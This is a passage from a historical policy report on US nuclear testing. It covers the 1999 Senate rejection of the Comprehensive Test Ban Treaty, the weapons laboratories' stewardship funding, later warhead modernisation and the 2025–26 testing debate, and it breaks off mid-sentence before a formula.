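Both sides used this mixture of confidence and caution at a hearing on 27 October 1997. Thad Cochran, the Republican who chaired it, said the Senate had to consider the directors' judgment but also ask, "Is this assurance good enough?" He read out remarks senior laboratory and Energy Department officials had made to his staff. One had said of the stewardship programme, "We hope it is good enough." According to Cochran, nearly all of them would have preferred to join the treaty later, when the programme was more mature.

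Carl Levin, a Democrat who supported the treaty, answered that few things in life come with guarantees. He thought the country had enough protection because the directors reported every year and a president could withdraw from the treaty to conduct tests.

James Schlesinger, the former Defense and Energy Secretary, argued that the directors had answered the wrong question. Officials had asked them how to do their best once testing had stopped, he said, rather than how to get the most confidence in the weapons, to which the obvious answer was periodic tests of one or two kilotons. This is a fair description of what happened in 1995, and Victor Reis, who ran the stewardship programme, confirmed part of it in a written answer to the committee. He said the directors had assured the White House that stewardship offered "the best chance" of maintaining the weapons under a ban, provided that support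 for it lasted, which is a weaker assurance than the one Clinton had announced.

But Schlesinger also admitted that there had "never been an adequate statistical basis for establishing weapon reliability", and that judging it had always taken a good deal of educated guesswork. The laboratories had not been able to guarantee the weapons even when they were testing them. His main complaint was that the guesswork would get worse as experienced people retired, and that the treaty would make the decline permanent.

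Robert Barker, a former weapons designer who worked for Tarter but spoke for himself, wanted at least six tests a year. Levin asked whether he would resume regular tests immediately. Barker said he would recommend it but did not expect it to happen. Levin then asked whether he disagreed with the latest certification of the stockpile, and Barker said he could not judge because he had not taken part in it.

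Barker was more persuasive when he pointed out that the country had given up testing before anyone had shown that the substitutes for it gave accurate results. In the late 1980s Congress had told the Energy Department to prepare for a possible test ban. The department planned to develop substitutes and compare their results with about ten real tests a year for ten years, but the halt to testing in 1992 ended this work. But Barker's plan would have required about a hundred more tests, which neither Congress nor the public was likely to accept after the Cold War.

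Two days later Pete Domenici, the New Mexico senator who oversaw the laboratories' budget, held a hearing on what the treaty would cost. Harry Reid, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, represented Nevada, where the tests had taken place. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), Reid said Congress had just provided about $4.2 billion for stewardship, $200 million more than the administration wanted. The Energy Department had since decided it needed $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Reid found it believable that officials were still learning what the programme required, and he expected they had more to learn.

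He also saw a problem with the promise to leave the treaty if an important weapon failed. By leaving, the president would tell the world that the weapon might not work, months or years before a test could fix it. An enemy might try to take advantage in the meantime. Reid proposed keeping the Nevada site ready to test quickly.

### Two years of waiting and a week of hearings

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that the treaty was "very low" on his committee's agenda, and kept it there until 1999. Democrats pressed for hearings and a vote. At the end of September 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, suddenly offered them a vote within two weeks, and they accepted.

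The Senate Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings in the week of 4 October. On the second day it heard from Defense Secretary William Cohen, Joint Chiefs chairman General Henry Shelton, Schlesinger and General Shalikashvili, according to the committee's *Witnesses* (1999). The laboratory directors testified on 7 October, the same day that Helms's committee held its final hearing.

### What the three directors promised

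Tarter (1999) gave the fullest statement in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*. He said that a strongly supported, sustained programme had "an excellent chance" of maintaining the weapons without tests, but that it was "not a sure thing". He had grown more optimistic since 1995, when, by his own account, he told Shalikashvili that the chance was "better than even".

His conditions were demanding. The new machines and computer codes had to be ready within about a decade, before the people with test experience had gone, and some of the machines were already late and over budget. The weapons also needed more repairs than anyone had expected in 1996, and the repairs competed with research for money. Tarter complained that the programme had received less than it requested every year. That is hard to reconcile with the extra $200 million Reid had described, unless Tarter meant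 the laboratories' own requests. But he had reason to worry, because the House had just tried to cut $600 million from the programme, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) reported.

He also worried about staffing. Spying allegations that year had led to plans for lie-detector tests and limits on contact with outside scientists, and recruiting had become harder. He would guarantee only that the laboratories could not maintain the stockpile without outstanding people, with or without nuclear testing.

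John Browne had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos. In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, Browne (1999) began by warning that nobody could take the weapons' safety and reliability for granted. He told the senators that four years' experience had made him confident that a "fully supported and sustained program" could maintain the weapons without tests (Ellis 1999, *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*, a State Department report). But inspectors were finding more defective components, and Washington kept giving the laboratory new duties without the money for them. Browne regarded the right to leave the treaty as a necessary hedge.

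Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most critical. He had defended the development of new warheads as a Los Alamos official in 1985, and had later represented the United States in talks on the 150-kiloton limit. Like the others, he discussed the difficulty of maintaining old weapons, but he also criticised the treaty itself. He objected to "an unverifiable zero" because the United States would obey the treaty strictly, while some other countries seemed to think it allowed very small explosions. He would have preferred a limit high enough for instruments to detect violations. If the senators chose to ratify the treaty, he wanted them to give the six safeguards more formal status, involve Congress continuously in assessing the weapons, and state more exactly what the treaty allowed.

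Sandia had the least to lose from a ban, so Robinson probably opposed it more because of his views on arms control than because of his laboratory's interests.

According to Ellis, the directors broadly agreed that they would know much more about the programme's success in five to ten years. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, compared the programme to servicing a car. A mechanic can replace the parts, he said, but cannot know whether the car will start without turning on the ignition. The comparison is a little misleading because a nuclear test destroys the warhead it checks, so even when the laboratories were testing, they had never tested the individual warheads that remained in the stockpile.

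Hecker thought Browne's testimony was just what he would have written himself. But he also thought Robinson had essentially called the treaty a bad idea, and that the other two directors had failed to distance themselves from him. Senators and reporters came away believing that all three opposed the treaty. None of the directors was likely to correct that impression by praising the treaty, because a test ban made their jobs harder. The administration now needed advocates, a role Hecker had declined in 1995.

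### The case against the treaty and the reply

Six former Defense Secretaries, including Schlesinger, opposed the treaty. John Foster, who had opposed the 1963 treaty when he was director of Livermore, also opposed this one on technical grounds in Foster (1999), *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr*.

Schlesinger argued that the treaty could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons it was meant to prevent. The United States had promised to protect its NATO allies and Japan, and he thought some of them might build their own weapons if they began to doubt American ones. He accepted that some loss of confidence in the weapons mattered much less than it would have during the Cold War, and that it would hardly matter to a country that wanted only to deter attacks on its own territory.

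Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch had doubts about stewardship, but in a letter they asked the Senate to postpone the vote rather than reject the treaty. They saw no urgent reason to decide, since the United States was not testing. A delay fitted the directors' estimate that they needed another five to ten years, and it gave moderate Republicans a respectable alternative to voting yes.

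Supporters replied that a delay also carried risks. Cohen, a former Republican senator, testified that a ban would deny a country a tool it needs "to acquire high confidence in its nuclear weapon designs", according to the State Department's *Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). He also warned that rejection would give other countries an excuse to test or acquire weapons, as Ellis (1999) reported in *Defense Secretary Cohen Urges Congress to Send Signal on Nonproliferation*.

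Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas argued against the treaty in a *Senate Floor Speech*. She cited Kathleen Bailey of Livermore, who had said that it asked countries to promise not to test weapons "they previously agreed not to acquire". This is a good argument against expecting the treaty to stop Iraq or North Korea, and a country does not need to test a simple fission bomb anyway. India and Pakistan, which had not agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, both tested in 1998 while the United States was observing its moratorium.

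The argument is much weaker for China, which already had thermonuclear weapons but had tested far less than the United States. Hecker, who did not consider himself a supporter of the treaty, had concluded by 2001 that its main effect was to freeze the Chinese programme. He said he would not go back to six or ten American tests a year, even if he could, because China would then feel free to test and learn more from it.

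A vote against the treaty was also unlikely to bring American testing back. Tarter had told Government Executive that he and the other directors could not imagine a political debate that would end in a return to frequent tests. Barker replied that rejection would at least leave future presidents free to test without first withdrawing from a treaty.

### Why the treaty lost

By the second week of October, the administration knew it did not have the votes. Clinton wrote to the Senate on 11 October to ask for a delay, which many senators in both parties wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). But the Senate had fixed the date of the vote by unanimous consent and needed unanimous consent to change it, and James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, had already announced he would object. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator answering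 "present", which left it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

Party explains most of this result. No Democrat voted no, and only four Republicans voted yes. The Senate had tried Clinton earlier that year after his impeachment, and few Republicans wanted to give him a success. Some Democrats saw the treaty's defeat as a chance to attack Republicans, according to the State Department's *Albright's Opening Remarks Before Senate Panel* (1999).

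The comparison with 1963 suggests that the directors' doubts could not have defeated the treaty by themselves. Livermore's director openly opposed the 1963 treaty, and the Senate still approved it with 80 votes. The Pentagon's leaders supported ratification both times. But in 1963 the Senate's Republican leader came to support the treaty after Kennedy gave him written promises, while in 1999 the Republican leader wanted the treaty to fail.

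The rushed timetable also hurt the treaty, mainly because it left no time to bargain over conditions that might have won over doubtful Republicans. Senators had had two years to consider the treaty by 1999, but most of them gave the subject little attention until the last two weeks. The Senate had also moved quickly in 1963, when it approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after the signing.

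Doubts about verification had a firmer basis. Tarter had told Kyl that the treaty's monitoring network should reliably detect, locate and identify ordinary explosions of about one kiloton or more, and that a 500-ton test would be useful for checking reliability. Another experienced nuclear power might therefore secretly carry out the kind of test that Livermore wanted but could not conduct. That country would have gained something, but probably not a new thermonuclear weapon, and it would have risked exposure by spies, satellites or inspectors. This did not reassure senators who already distrusted Russia and China.

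The White House prepared badly. Hecker blamed it for serious blunders and said it should have known the treaty would have a hard time in the Senate. Reis thought the treaty lost because senators never debated it and the safeguards as a single package, although he was not sure whether the administration or Congress was at fault. Reis had designed the programme at the centre of those safeguards and naturally thought them important, but Robinson's request for more formal safeguards suggests there was something to negotiate over.

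A warmer endorsement from the directors might have won a few more Republicans, but it is very unlikely to have won 19. Kyl and his allies had made up their minds long before the hearings. The directors' caution mattered more to senators who were uneasy about the treaty and wanted a reason to vote no that did not sound partisan.

### General Shalikashvili's review

In January 2000 Clinton asked General Shalikashvili, by then retired, to lead a new effort to get the treaty ratified. He talked to senators and experts and visited Los Alamos, where he and Hecker went back over their 1995 Pentagon conversation. Hecker had the impression that Shalikashvili had accepted the ban somewhat reluctantly in 1995 and now supported it with more conviction.

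Shalikashvili reported in January 2001 that the treaty was in the country's interest. He recommended more money and attention for verification and stewardship. To answer the objection that the ban would be permanent, he proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years. If they still had grave doubts about its value after a review, the president would be prepared to withdraw. The reviews would have given critics a regular chance to ask whether stewardship was working, much as annual certification did for the directors.

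Clinton left office the same month. Colin Powell, his successor's nominee for Secretary of State, had told Congress as chairman of the Joint Chiefs that the country needed nuclear tests to keep its weapons safe. At his confirmation hearing, Powell said the new administration would not ask the Senate to ratify the treaty in its next session.

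## 2000 to 2026: continued funding without a ratified treaty

George W. Bush, who became president in January 2001, never asked the Senate to reconsider the test ban treaty it had rejected. But neither he nor any of his successors resumed testing, and Congress kept funding the laboratories' Stockpile Stewardship programme, which was meant to make a test ban tolerable.

American law does little to enforce the halt in testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the 1992 amendment prohibited tests only until another country carried one out after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. The American signature on the treaty is a stronger constraint. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, argues that the United States could not legally test without first formally withdrawing. But a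 president who wanted to test could withdraw, so since 1998 the halt has depended mainly on presidents not wanting to test.

In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences committee backed the laboratory directors' 1995 judgment. It concluded that the country could keep confidence in its existing weapons without tests, provided the government funded the work adequately and spent the money on the right tasks. It also thought that a world in which many countries tested freely would threaten the United States more than one in which a few cheated on a ban. Harold Agnew, who had claimed credit for turning Carter against a test ban, served on the committee. His agreement counts for more than most, although he could now point to a research programme that had not existed in 1978.

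### A new warhead to avoid new tests

The laboratories still worried that repeated repairs would make old weapons too different from the versions designers had tested, so they proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress started the programme in late 2004 with $9 million. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on the weapons budget, had just blocked money for a bomb to destroy buried bunkers. He wanted designers to work on sturdier replacements for existing warheads instead of weapons for new missions.

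The technical argument started from warhead weight. Cold War designers had made warheads as light as possible, which left some primaries with little energy to spare. After the Cold War, each Trident submarine missile carried fewer warheads, so each warhead could be heavier. Designers could use the extra weight for a primary that delivered far more energy than the secondary needed, for insensitive high explosive, and for parts that were easy to manufacture. The wider margin would make a future laboratory director less likely to find a fault that only a nuclear test could resolve. Miller and colleagues had accepted much of this argument in 1987, so the laboratories did not invent it to win a new project.

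Critics replied that the country would be replacing weapons that had worked in tests with one that had never been tested. Designers would have to calculate the new margin, and the unexplained yield loss in the W84 had shown that experienced designers could misjudge even modest changes. A future president or admiral might also insist on a test before relying on the weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts have the same worry about today's new designs.

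Livermore tried to meet this objection by basing its design on a primary it had tested before 1992. NNSA chose Livermore's design over one from Los Alamos in March 2007, largely because it expected Livermore's to be easier to certify without a test. JASON reviewed the plan that year and found that certification without a test was not yet assured.

The 2006 finding that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years had made a replacement warhead less urgent. Peter Visclosky, the Indiana Democrat who had succeeded David Hobson as chairman of the House energy and water appropriations subcommittee, wanted the administration to explain what the country needed its nuclear weapons for before designing another. Congress refused the $89 million that NNSA requested for the Reliable Replacement Warhead for fiscal year 2008 and refused money again for 2009. President Barack Obama then cancelled the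 programme.

The laboratories had a respectable technical case for a new weapon and the administration's support, but they could not get the majority they needed in both houses of Congress. Blocking a treaty took only 34 senators, and the laboratories' doubts could help them do it.

### The trade of 2010

In April 2009 Obama promised to pursue ratification of the test ban treaty "immediately and aggressively". In June the Congressional Research Service suggested that the debate might change few minds, but that bargaining over safeguards could win votes, since some senators might support the treaty in return for promises to strengthen the weapons programme.

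The bargain came a year later, over New START, which Obama and the Russian president signed in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It did not restrict testing, and the laboratories would still have to look after every type of warhead, but like the test ban treaty, it needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Jon Kyl, who had led the opposition to the test ban treaty, was now the Republicans' main negotiator on New START. In 2008 he and two other Republican senators had written to President Bush about what they called a decline in the nuclear deterrent, and he wanted money to reverse it.

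In May 2010 the administration promised $80 billion over ten years for NNSA's weapons work. On 15 July the three laboratory directors, George Miller of Livermore, Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and Paul Hommert of Sandia, told senators that New START would not stop them from maintaining the weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010). Miller, now Livermore's director, had argued for continued testing in 1987 and 1993. The directors also warned that rejecting the treaty could hurt recruitment, because good scientists were reluctant to join a programme that politicians kept fighting over.

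The directors also pointed out that NNSA's funding had fallen every year since 2006, and praised the 13 per cent increase proposed for 2011. Senators from both parties noticed that much of the promised growth would come in 2016 or later, when other politicians would be responsible for delivering it. John McCain cited a letter in which ten former laboratory directors expressed concern about Obama's strong preference for refurbishing old warheads over replacing them. Miller said their concern was legitimate but the policy was workable.

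Kyl held out for more money, and in November the administration added about $4 billion over five years, which brought the ten-year total to roughly $85 billion. On 1 December the three directors told the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee in a letter that they were very pleased with the larger plan, and that it would let them maintain the weapons under the treaty's limits with acceptable risk. The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favour. Kyl voted against it, although he had got most of the money he wanted.

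The directors had found the treaty acceptable in July, before the November funding increase, and it threatened very little of their work, so the administration did not simply buy their testimony. But it had already offered the first $80 billion by then, and their December letter explicitly linked the treaty to the funding. The letter was most useful to Republicans who were inclined to vote yes and wanted proof that the weapons complex would not suffer.

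For fiscal year 2012 Congress provided $7.2 billion of the $7.6 billion requested for weapons work, and the administration soon postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos. Republicans complained that Obama had broken his word. Later budgets more than made up the difference. By 2020 Congress was providing about $12.5 billion a year, while the 2010 plan had called for less than $10 billion. Spending has kept growing since New START expired in February 2026.

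### A better technical case, and still no vote

In 2012 a new National Academies committee on the test ban found that the country was better able to maintain its weapons without tests than the 2002 committee had expected. It thought the country could keep doing so for the foreseeable future, again on condition that the government provided enough resources and stayed committed to the work. The members included Bruce Tarter, who had told the Senate in 1999 that the programme was "not a sure thing".

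Marvin Adams, a nuclear engineer, ran NNSA's weapons programmes. While in that job, he told reporters in Nevada that, on purely technical grounds, subcritical experiments and the rest of the stewardship programme could give him the information he needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

Both committees included people with long careers in the weapons laboratories, and both attached a condition that suited the laboratories. That is a reason for caution about how much money the work needs, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding on tests, because people in the same profession had argued the opposite for decades.

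In 1999 the laboratory directors had asked for five to ten more years to judge the programme. A technical report in 2012 was more encouraging, but it did little to remove the remaining obstacle, which was political. Obama never brought the treaty to a vote. Republicans had gained Senate seats in 2010, and he had already used his best bargaining chip, the modernisation money, to secure New START.

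### Seven warheads at once

The planners of 1993 expected the laboratories to look after a shrinking stockpile with no major change in weapon types. The Congressional Research Service reports that NNSA plans to work on seven warhead modernisation programmes at once in fiscal year 2027 and to authorise further "future concept programs". Brandon Williams, the agency's administrator, described its role as "greater than at any point since the Manhattan Project" in his *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026).

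One of the seven is the W87-1, for the Air Force's new Sentinel missile. NNSA requested $649 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The W93 is for submarine-launched missiles. Another warhead, the W80-5, will arm a new sea-launched cruise missile and belongs to the same family as the weapon that failed in the cold in the early 1980s. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would allow up to two more new or modified weapons.

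NNSA intends to certify these warheads without nuclear tests by staying close to designs that worked in earlier tests. The W87-1 is based on the existing W87, and the agency has said that the W93 will draw on nuclear components that are already deployed or were tested before 1992. Livermore proposed much the same method for the replacement warhead. Congress is now funding several programmes similar to the one it refused in 2007, perhaps because Russia and China look more threatening than they did then.

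The W87-1 also needs newly made pits. The country's pit factory, Rocky Flats in Colorado, stopped production in 1989 after federal agents raided it over environmental violations, and Los Alamos has made only small numbers since. Congress now requires NNSA to reach 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible. Under a 2018 plan, Los Alamos would make 30 of these and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would make 50 in a converted building. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that NNSA had no complete cost estimate, and put the likely cost of reaching this capacity at $18 billion to $24 billion or more.

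Replacing the pits in all of the stockpile's roughly 3,700 weapons would take about 46 years at 80 pits a year. If production reached that rate in 2030, the work would finish around 2076, when a typical pit from the present stockpile would be more than 90 years old. JASON estimated in 2006 that most primaries would last at least a century.

On these figures, the plan would finish with a little time to spare. That is a reason to have a working factory, because a country that waited until pits began to fail could not replace them quickly. But the figures don't justify a great rush, and they leave out the possibility of reusing old pits from dismantled weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would nonetheless raise the target to at least 180 pits a year by 2050, a rate that would replace the whole stockpile in about 21 years.

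Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting safety corners and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem its own scientific advisers have not found. Members of Congress raised pit production at all five of the 2026 hearings that the Congressional Research Service lists. The House Appropriations Committee wants to give NNSA a fifth less than it requested for weapons, partly because the agency had $2.6 billion in uncommitted funds. The two armed services committees, which set policy but do not provide money, supported nearly the full request.

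Other critics link the new pits to testing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico warned in a press release, *Trump Orders Nuclear Weapons Testing for New Nuclear Arms Race* (2025), that pits from Los Alamos could turn a presidential threat to test into a real programme. The risk seems modest as long as the new pits closely copy tested ones, but it would grow if designers used the restored factories and larger budgets to move further from tested designs.

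### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He cited other countries' testing programmes as the reason and said the process would begin immediately, according to Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025).

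Nobody was sure what Trump meant by his testing order. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) points out that Vladimir Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, but these were trials of delivery systems, not nuclear explosions. The United States regularly flies its own missiles without live warheads. Trump might have wanted full-scale underground explosions, or very small ones like those that American officials suspected Russia and China of conducting. He had also addressed the order to the Pentagon, although the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear tests.

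Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered the mildest interpretation of the order four days later. "These are not nuclear explosions," he told Fox News, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Official Signals No US Nuclear Test Blasts Planned For Now* (2025). He expected "system tests" of the other parts of a weapon, to check that they would set up the nuclear explosion correctly. The laboratories had done such work for decades, so on this reading the order changed very little. But Wright said he was describing the tests under discussion "right now".

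According to the Arms Control Association, his department also told the White House privately that explosive tests were unnecessary and would do more harm than good. Members of Congress introduced bills to block the tests. In March 2026, while officials were still working out how to carry out the order, Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command told senators that he saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026).

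The laboratory directors give their views mainly in secret annual letters, so outsiders have to rely on people who have read them. Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos, writes in *Nuclear Weapons Testing* that no letter has ever called for a return to testing. Ernest Moniz, a former Energy Secretary, said much the same in his *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*. Both men oppose new tests, but Wright, Trump's Energy Secretary, agreed with them on this point. In May 2026 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory directors had again certified the weapons as reliable. His testimony was reported by the Russian state news agency TASS and in a trade newsletter article, *Wright* (Salem 2026).

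Wright added that a president might want a nuclear test for other reasons. Williams agreed that the question had a geopolitical side and said the decision belonged to the president.

In 2020 officials in Trump's first administration discussed a nuclear test as a way to press Russia and China into arms talks. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, argued that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles.

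Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos when the halt began, answered in November 2025 that tests would have the opposite effect. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China about 45, and American computers and experiments are better, so the countries that are behind would gain most from more testing. The specialists quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025), an article for Defense News, agreed. Rabi had told Eisenhower much the same about the Soviet Union in 1957. O'Brien's argument works only if Russia and China would not test while the United States did, and Putin has said that Russia would.

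The laboratories' advice now weighs against testing, the opposite of the advice they gave Eisenhower and Carter. When the president talked about resuming tests in 2025, the laboratories' confidence in their weapons was one of the best arguments against doing so. But that confidence would not prevent a president from testing for political effect.

### The accusation against China

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave the phrase "equal basis" a more definite meaning by accusing China of conducting a small nuclear test. The alleged explosion took place in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. The State Department had claimed since 2019 that Russia had done experiments that produced a nuclear yield, but it had been vaguer about China.

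Outsiders have not been able to confirm it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for the treaty, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismometers were inconclusive. The network may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical explosion or a minor earthquake. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but the government has not published enough for others to check.

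If the treaty were in force, a member country could ask for inspectors to visit the site at short notice. The treaty is not in force because the Senate rejected it in 1999 and because China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so.

The dispute lends some support to Paul Robinson, the Sandia director who complained in 1999 about "an unverifiable zero". The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia and China may think the treaty permits hydronuclear experiments. This may not matter much militarily, since the leaders of the American laboratories had little use for such experiments by 2012. Matching China with a tiny explosion would therefore satisfy a demand for equality but teach American designers little.

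Kimball would rather have the nuclear powers agree on technical checks at one another's test sites. The American government has shown some interest in such ideas. In 2026 it sent Russia and China proposals on transparency and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the government was discussing such visits with China.

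### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, more than 13 months after Trump's order, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test. On 30 September, NNSA set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The last acknowledged nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017.

Under current policy, NNSA is expected to be able to conduct a nuclear explosive test of a stockpile weapon, with only limited instruments, within 36 months of a president's decision. The agency has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and relies on its subcritical experiments to keep crews in practice. The National Academies found in 2012 that safety and environmental rules would delay a test more than equipment would.

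Those rules grew out of a 1970 underground test called Baneberry, which Wallace recalls vented a radioactive cloud 10,000 feet high and contaminated 86 workers. The government then set up a panel to review the geology of every test, and only four of the 200 or more that followed leaked. A president could declare an emergency and waive the rules, but that would risk another accident like Baneberry. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute close to the administration, wants to cut the preparation time to six months, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked NNSA for a briefing on its readiness.

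Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, so the treaty now lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

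## Did the funding buy the laboratories' consent?

The funding helped win the laboratories' consent, but it would probably not have been enough if they had still had a good chance of keeping their tests. Participants and close observers have explained the consent in four ways. Some think the government simply bought it. Others think the laboratory directors had concluded as scientists that the country could manage without tests. A third view is that the directors were carrying out a decision that belonged to the president, and a fourth is that they knew testing was politically finished and took the best offer they could get.

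### The case that it was a purchase

In *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (1999), Mello, Lichterman and Weida call the programme a "political payoff" to end the laboratories' long and successful resistance to a test ban. They write that the government bought the laboratories' acquiescence "behind closed doors" by promising $4.5 billion a year for ten years. They think that without the money, the laboratories could probably have undercut this treaty as they had earlier ones.

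Their best evidence is the budget. Spending on weapons work fell to $3.2 billion in fiscal year 1995, its lowest level since the end of the Cold War, and the Energy Department requested $4.53 billion for 2000. They estimated that roughly similar work had cost about $4 billion a year, in 1999 dollars, during the Cold War, when the country was still designing and testing new weapons. They thought more than half of the new budget was unnecessary even for a very large stockpile. But some of the money went to factories in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee because, as one insider put it, the laboratories by themselves "could not pull the train" in Congress. The money for the factories did not win the directors' consent, though it may have won votes.

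Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), is the critics' favourite example. In their published interview, Kurokawa asked von Hippel whether the laboratories got their new budget in exchange for not opposing the test ban. Von Hippel, who had been in the room when Sandia's director suggested a deal, answered "Right" and listed what each laboratory received, beginning with NIF. Mello and his co-authors quote the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote in 1997 that only a portion of NIF bore directly on stewardship. He thought much of that portion had more to do with keeping up expertise in case the test ban collapsed than with maintaining existing weapons. As late as 2012, Physics Today's *Nature contradicts key officials concerning National Ignition Facility's original mission* described open disagreement about whether the laser's main purpose had been fusion energy or weapons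 work.

NIF's unclear purpose is what one would expect if officials chose it partly to keep Livermore content. But Livermore already ran a large fusion laser, and the Galvin task force supported NIF although it proposed ending the laboratory's weapons design work. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) opposed the laser in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, yet they quote a JASON study that said NIF would come closer than any other laboratory method to several important conditions in a weapon. The bargain probably made NIF much easier to fund, but nobody invented the project to buy Livermore's consent.

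Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary came close to confirming that the funding bought the laboratories' consent. In September 1995 she said that maintaining all three laboratories "is the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing". Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* (1995) adds that in February she had been "favorably disposed" to phasing out Livermore's weapons work. She said she had since learned that doing so would save just under $50 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the $4 billion programme. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, thought the decision had more to do with politics than with science or defence.

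Her word "price" could mean the cost of maintaining weapons without tests, or the cost of winning over people who might object. The same money could do both, so the budget alone cannot show whether the funding bought the laboratories' consent.

Supporters of testing have made much the same accusation as the disarmament campaigners. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Hecker recalled that Senator Kyl and many others were disappointed that he had not taken a "Harold Agnew-like stance", and that he had heard "in many places that I sold out". Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume testing, made the accusation again in 2025. According to a reply by Miller, Schneider wrote that "vested interests have developed at the labs" and that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise".

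These critics contradict each other about the weapons. Mello thinks inspection and repair are enough, which would mean the directors gave sound advice but asked too much money for it. Schneider thinks the weapons are becoming less reliable without tests, in which case the directors gave bad advice, whatever their reasons.

### Judgment, duty and survival

George Miller makes the fullest case that the laboratories' advice rests on technical judgment. In March 1992, as a senior Livermore manager, he told a House panel that it would be "imprudent" to accept further limits on testing. In 2025, long retired as the laboratory's director, he concluded that the country does not currently need tests. He gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that until late in the testing era, designers mostly needed to find out whether new ideas would work, while their successors mostly study how ageing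 and small alterations affect weapons that have already worked. The second is that scientists have since used better computer models to explain many of the anomalies that puzzled his generation.

He also writes, contrary to what many people remember, that nuclear weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests," because there were never enough tests. Experts certified the weapons, using tests as one source of evidence. This is consistent with the statistics and with his 1987 report, although in 1987 he thought the experts' judgment would decay without tests.

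Miller helped design the stewardship programme and ran the part of Livermore that was building NIF, so he is partly judging his own work. But he is more credible than someone who only praised the programme, because he names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories and wants outsiders with full access to the secret data to review the case for confidence in the weapons. By his account, nobody has done such a review since 1999.

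Hecker put more weight on duty. He thought a president must be able to ask a laboratory director whether giving up tests is "really a dumb idea" that endangers the country, and that the director must say so if it is. Otherwise, in his view, the president decides and the laboratory does its best with the decision. He said he had followed his conscience and had never felt a need to apologise.

He said he had known since 1992 that testing was over, and he did not expect his laboratory to get a full testing programme: "Nobody is going to give us that." The realistic alternatives were an occasional test or a lively research programme, and he said choosing between them was "really the decision that I had to make in the end".

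A conversation with Stirling Colgate, a veteran Los Alamos physicist, helped Hecker choose. Colgate asked whether he believed Israel had nuclear bombs, and Hecker said yes. Colgate asked whether Israel had tested them, and Hecker wasn't sure, but thought it had done so at most once. Colgate then asked whether the bombs would work. Hecker said they would, and when Colgate asked why, he answered, "Because they have smart people." He told his interviewer that this had come back to him many times.

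The story explains why Hecker thought recruitment was so important. This belief was also convenient for him as a laboratory director, because a programme that attracts clever people keeps a laboratory running.

### A rule for accepting a ban

Hecker's reasoning amounts to a simple rule, though the formula and the numbers below are this report's own and he never put it in these terms. It is rational for a laboratory to consent to a ban if

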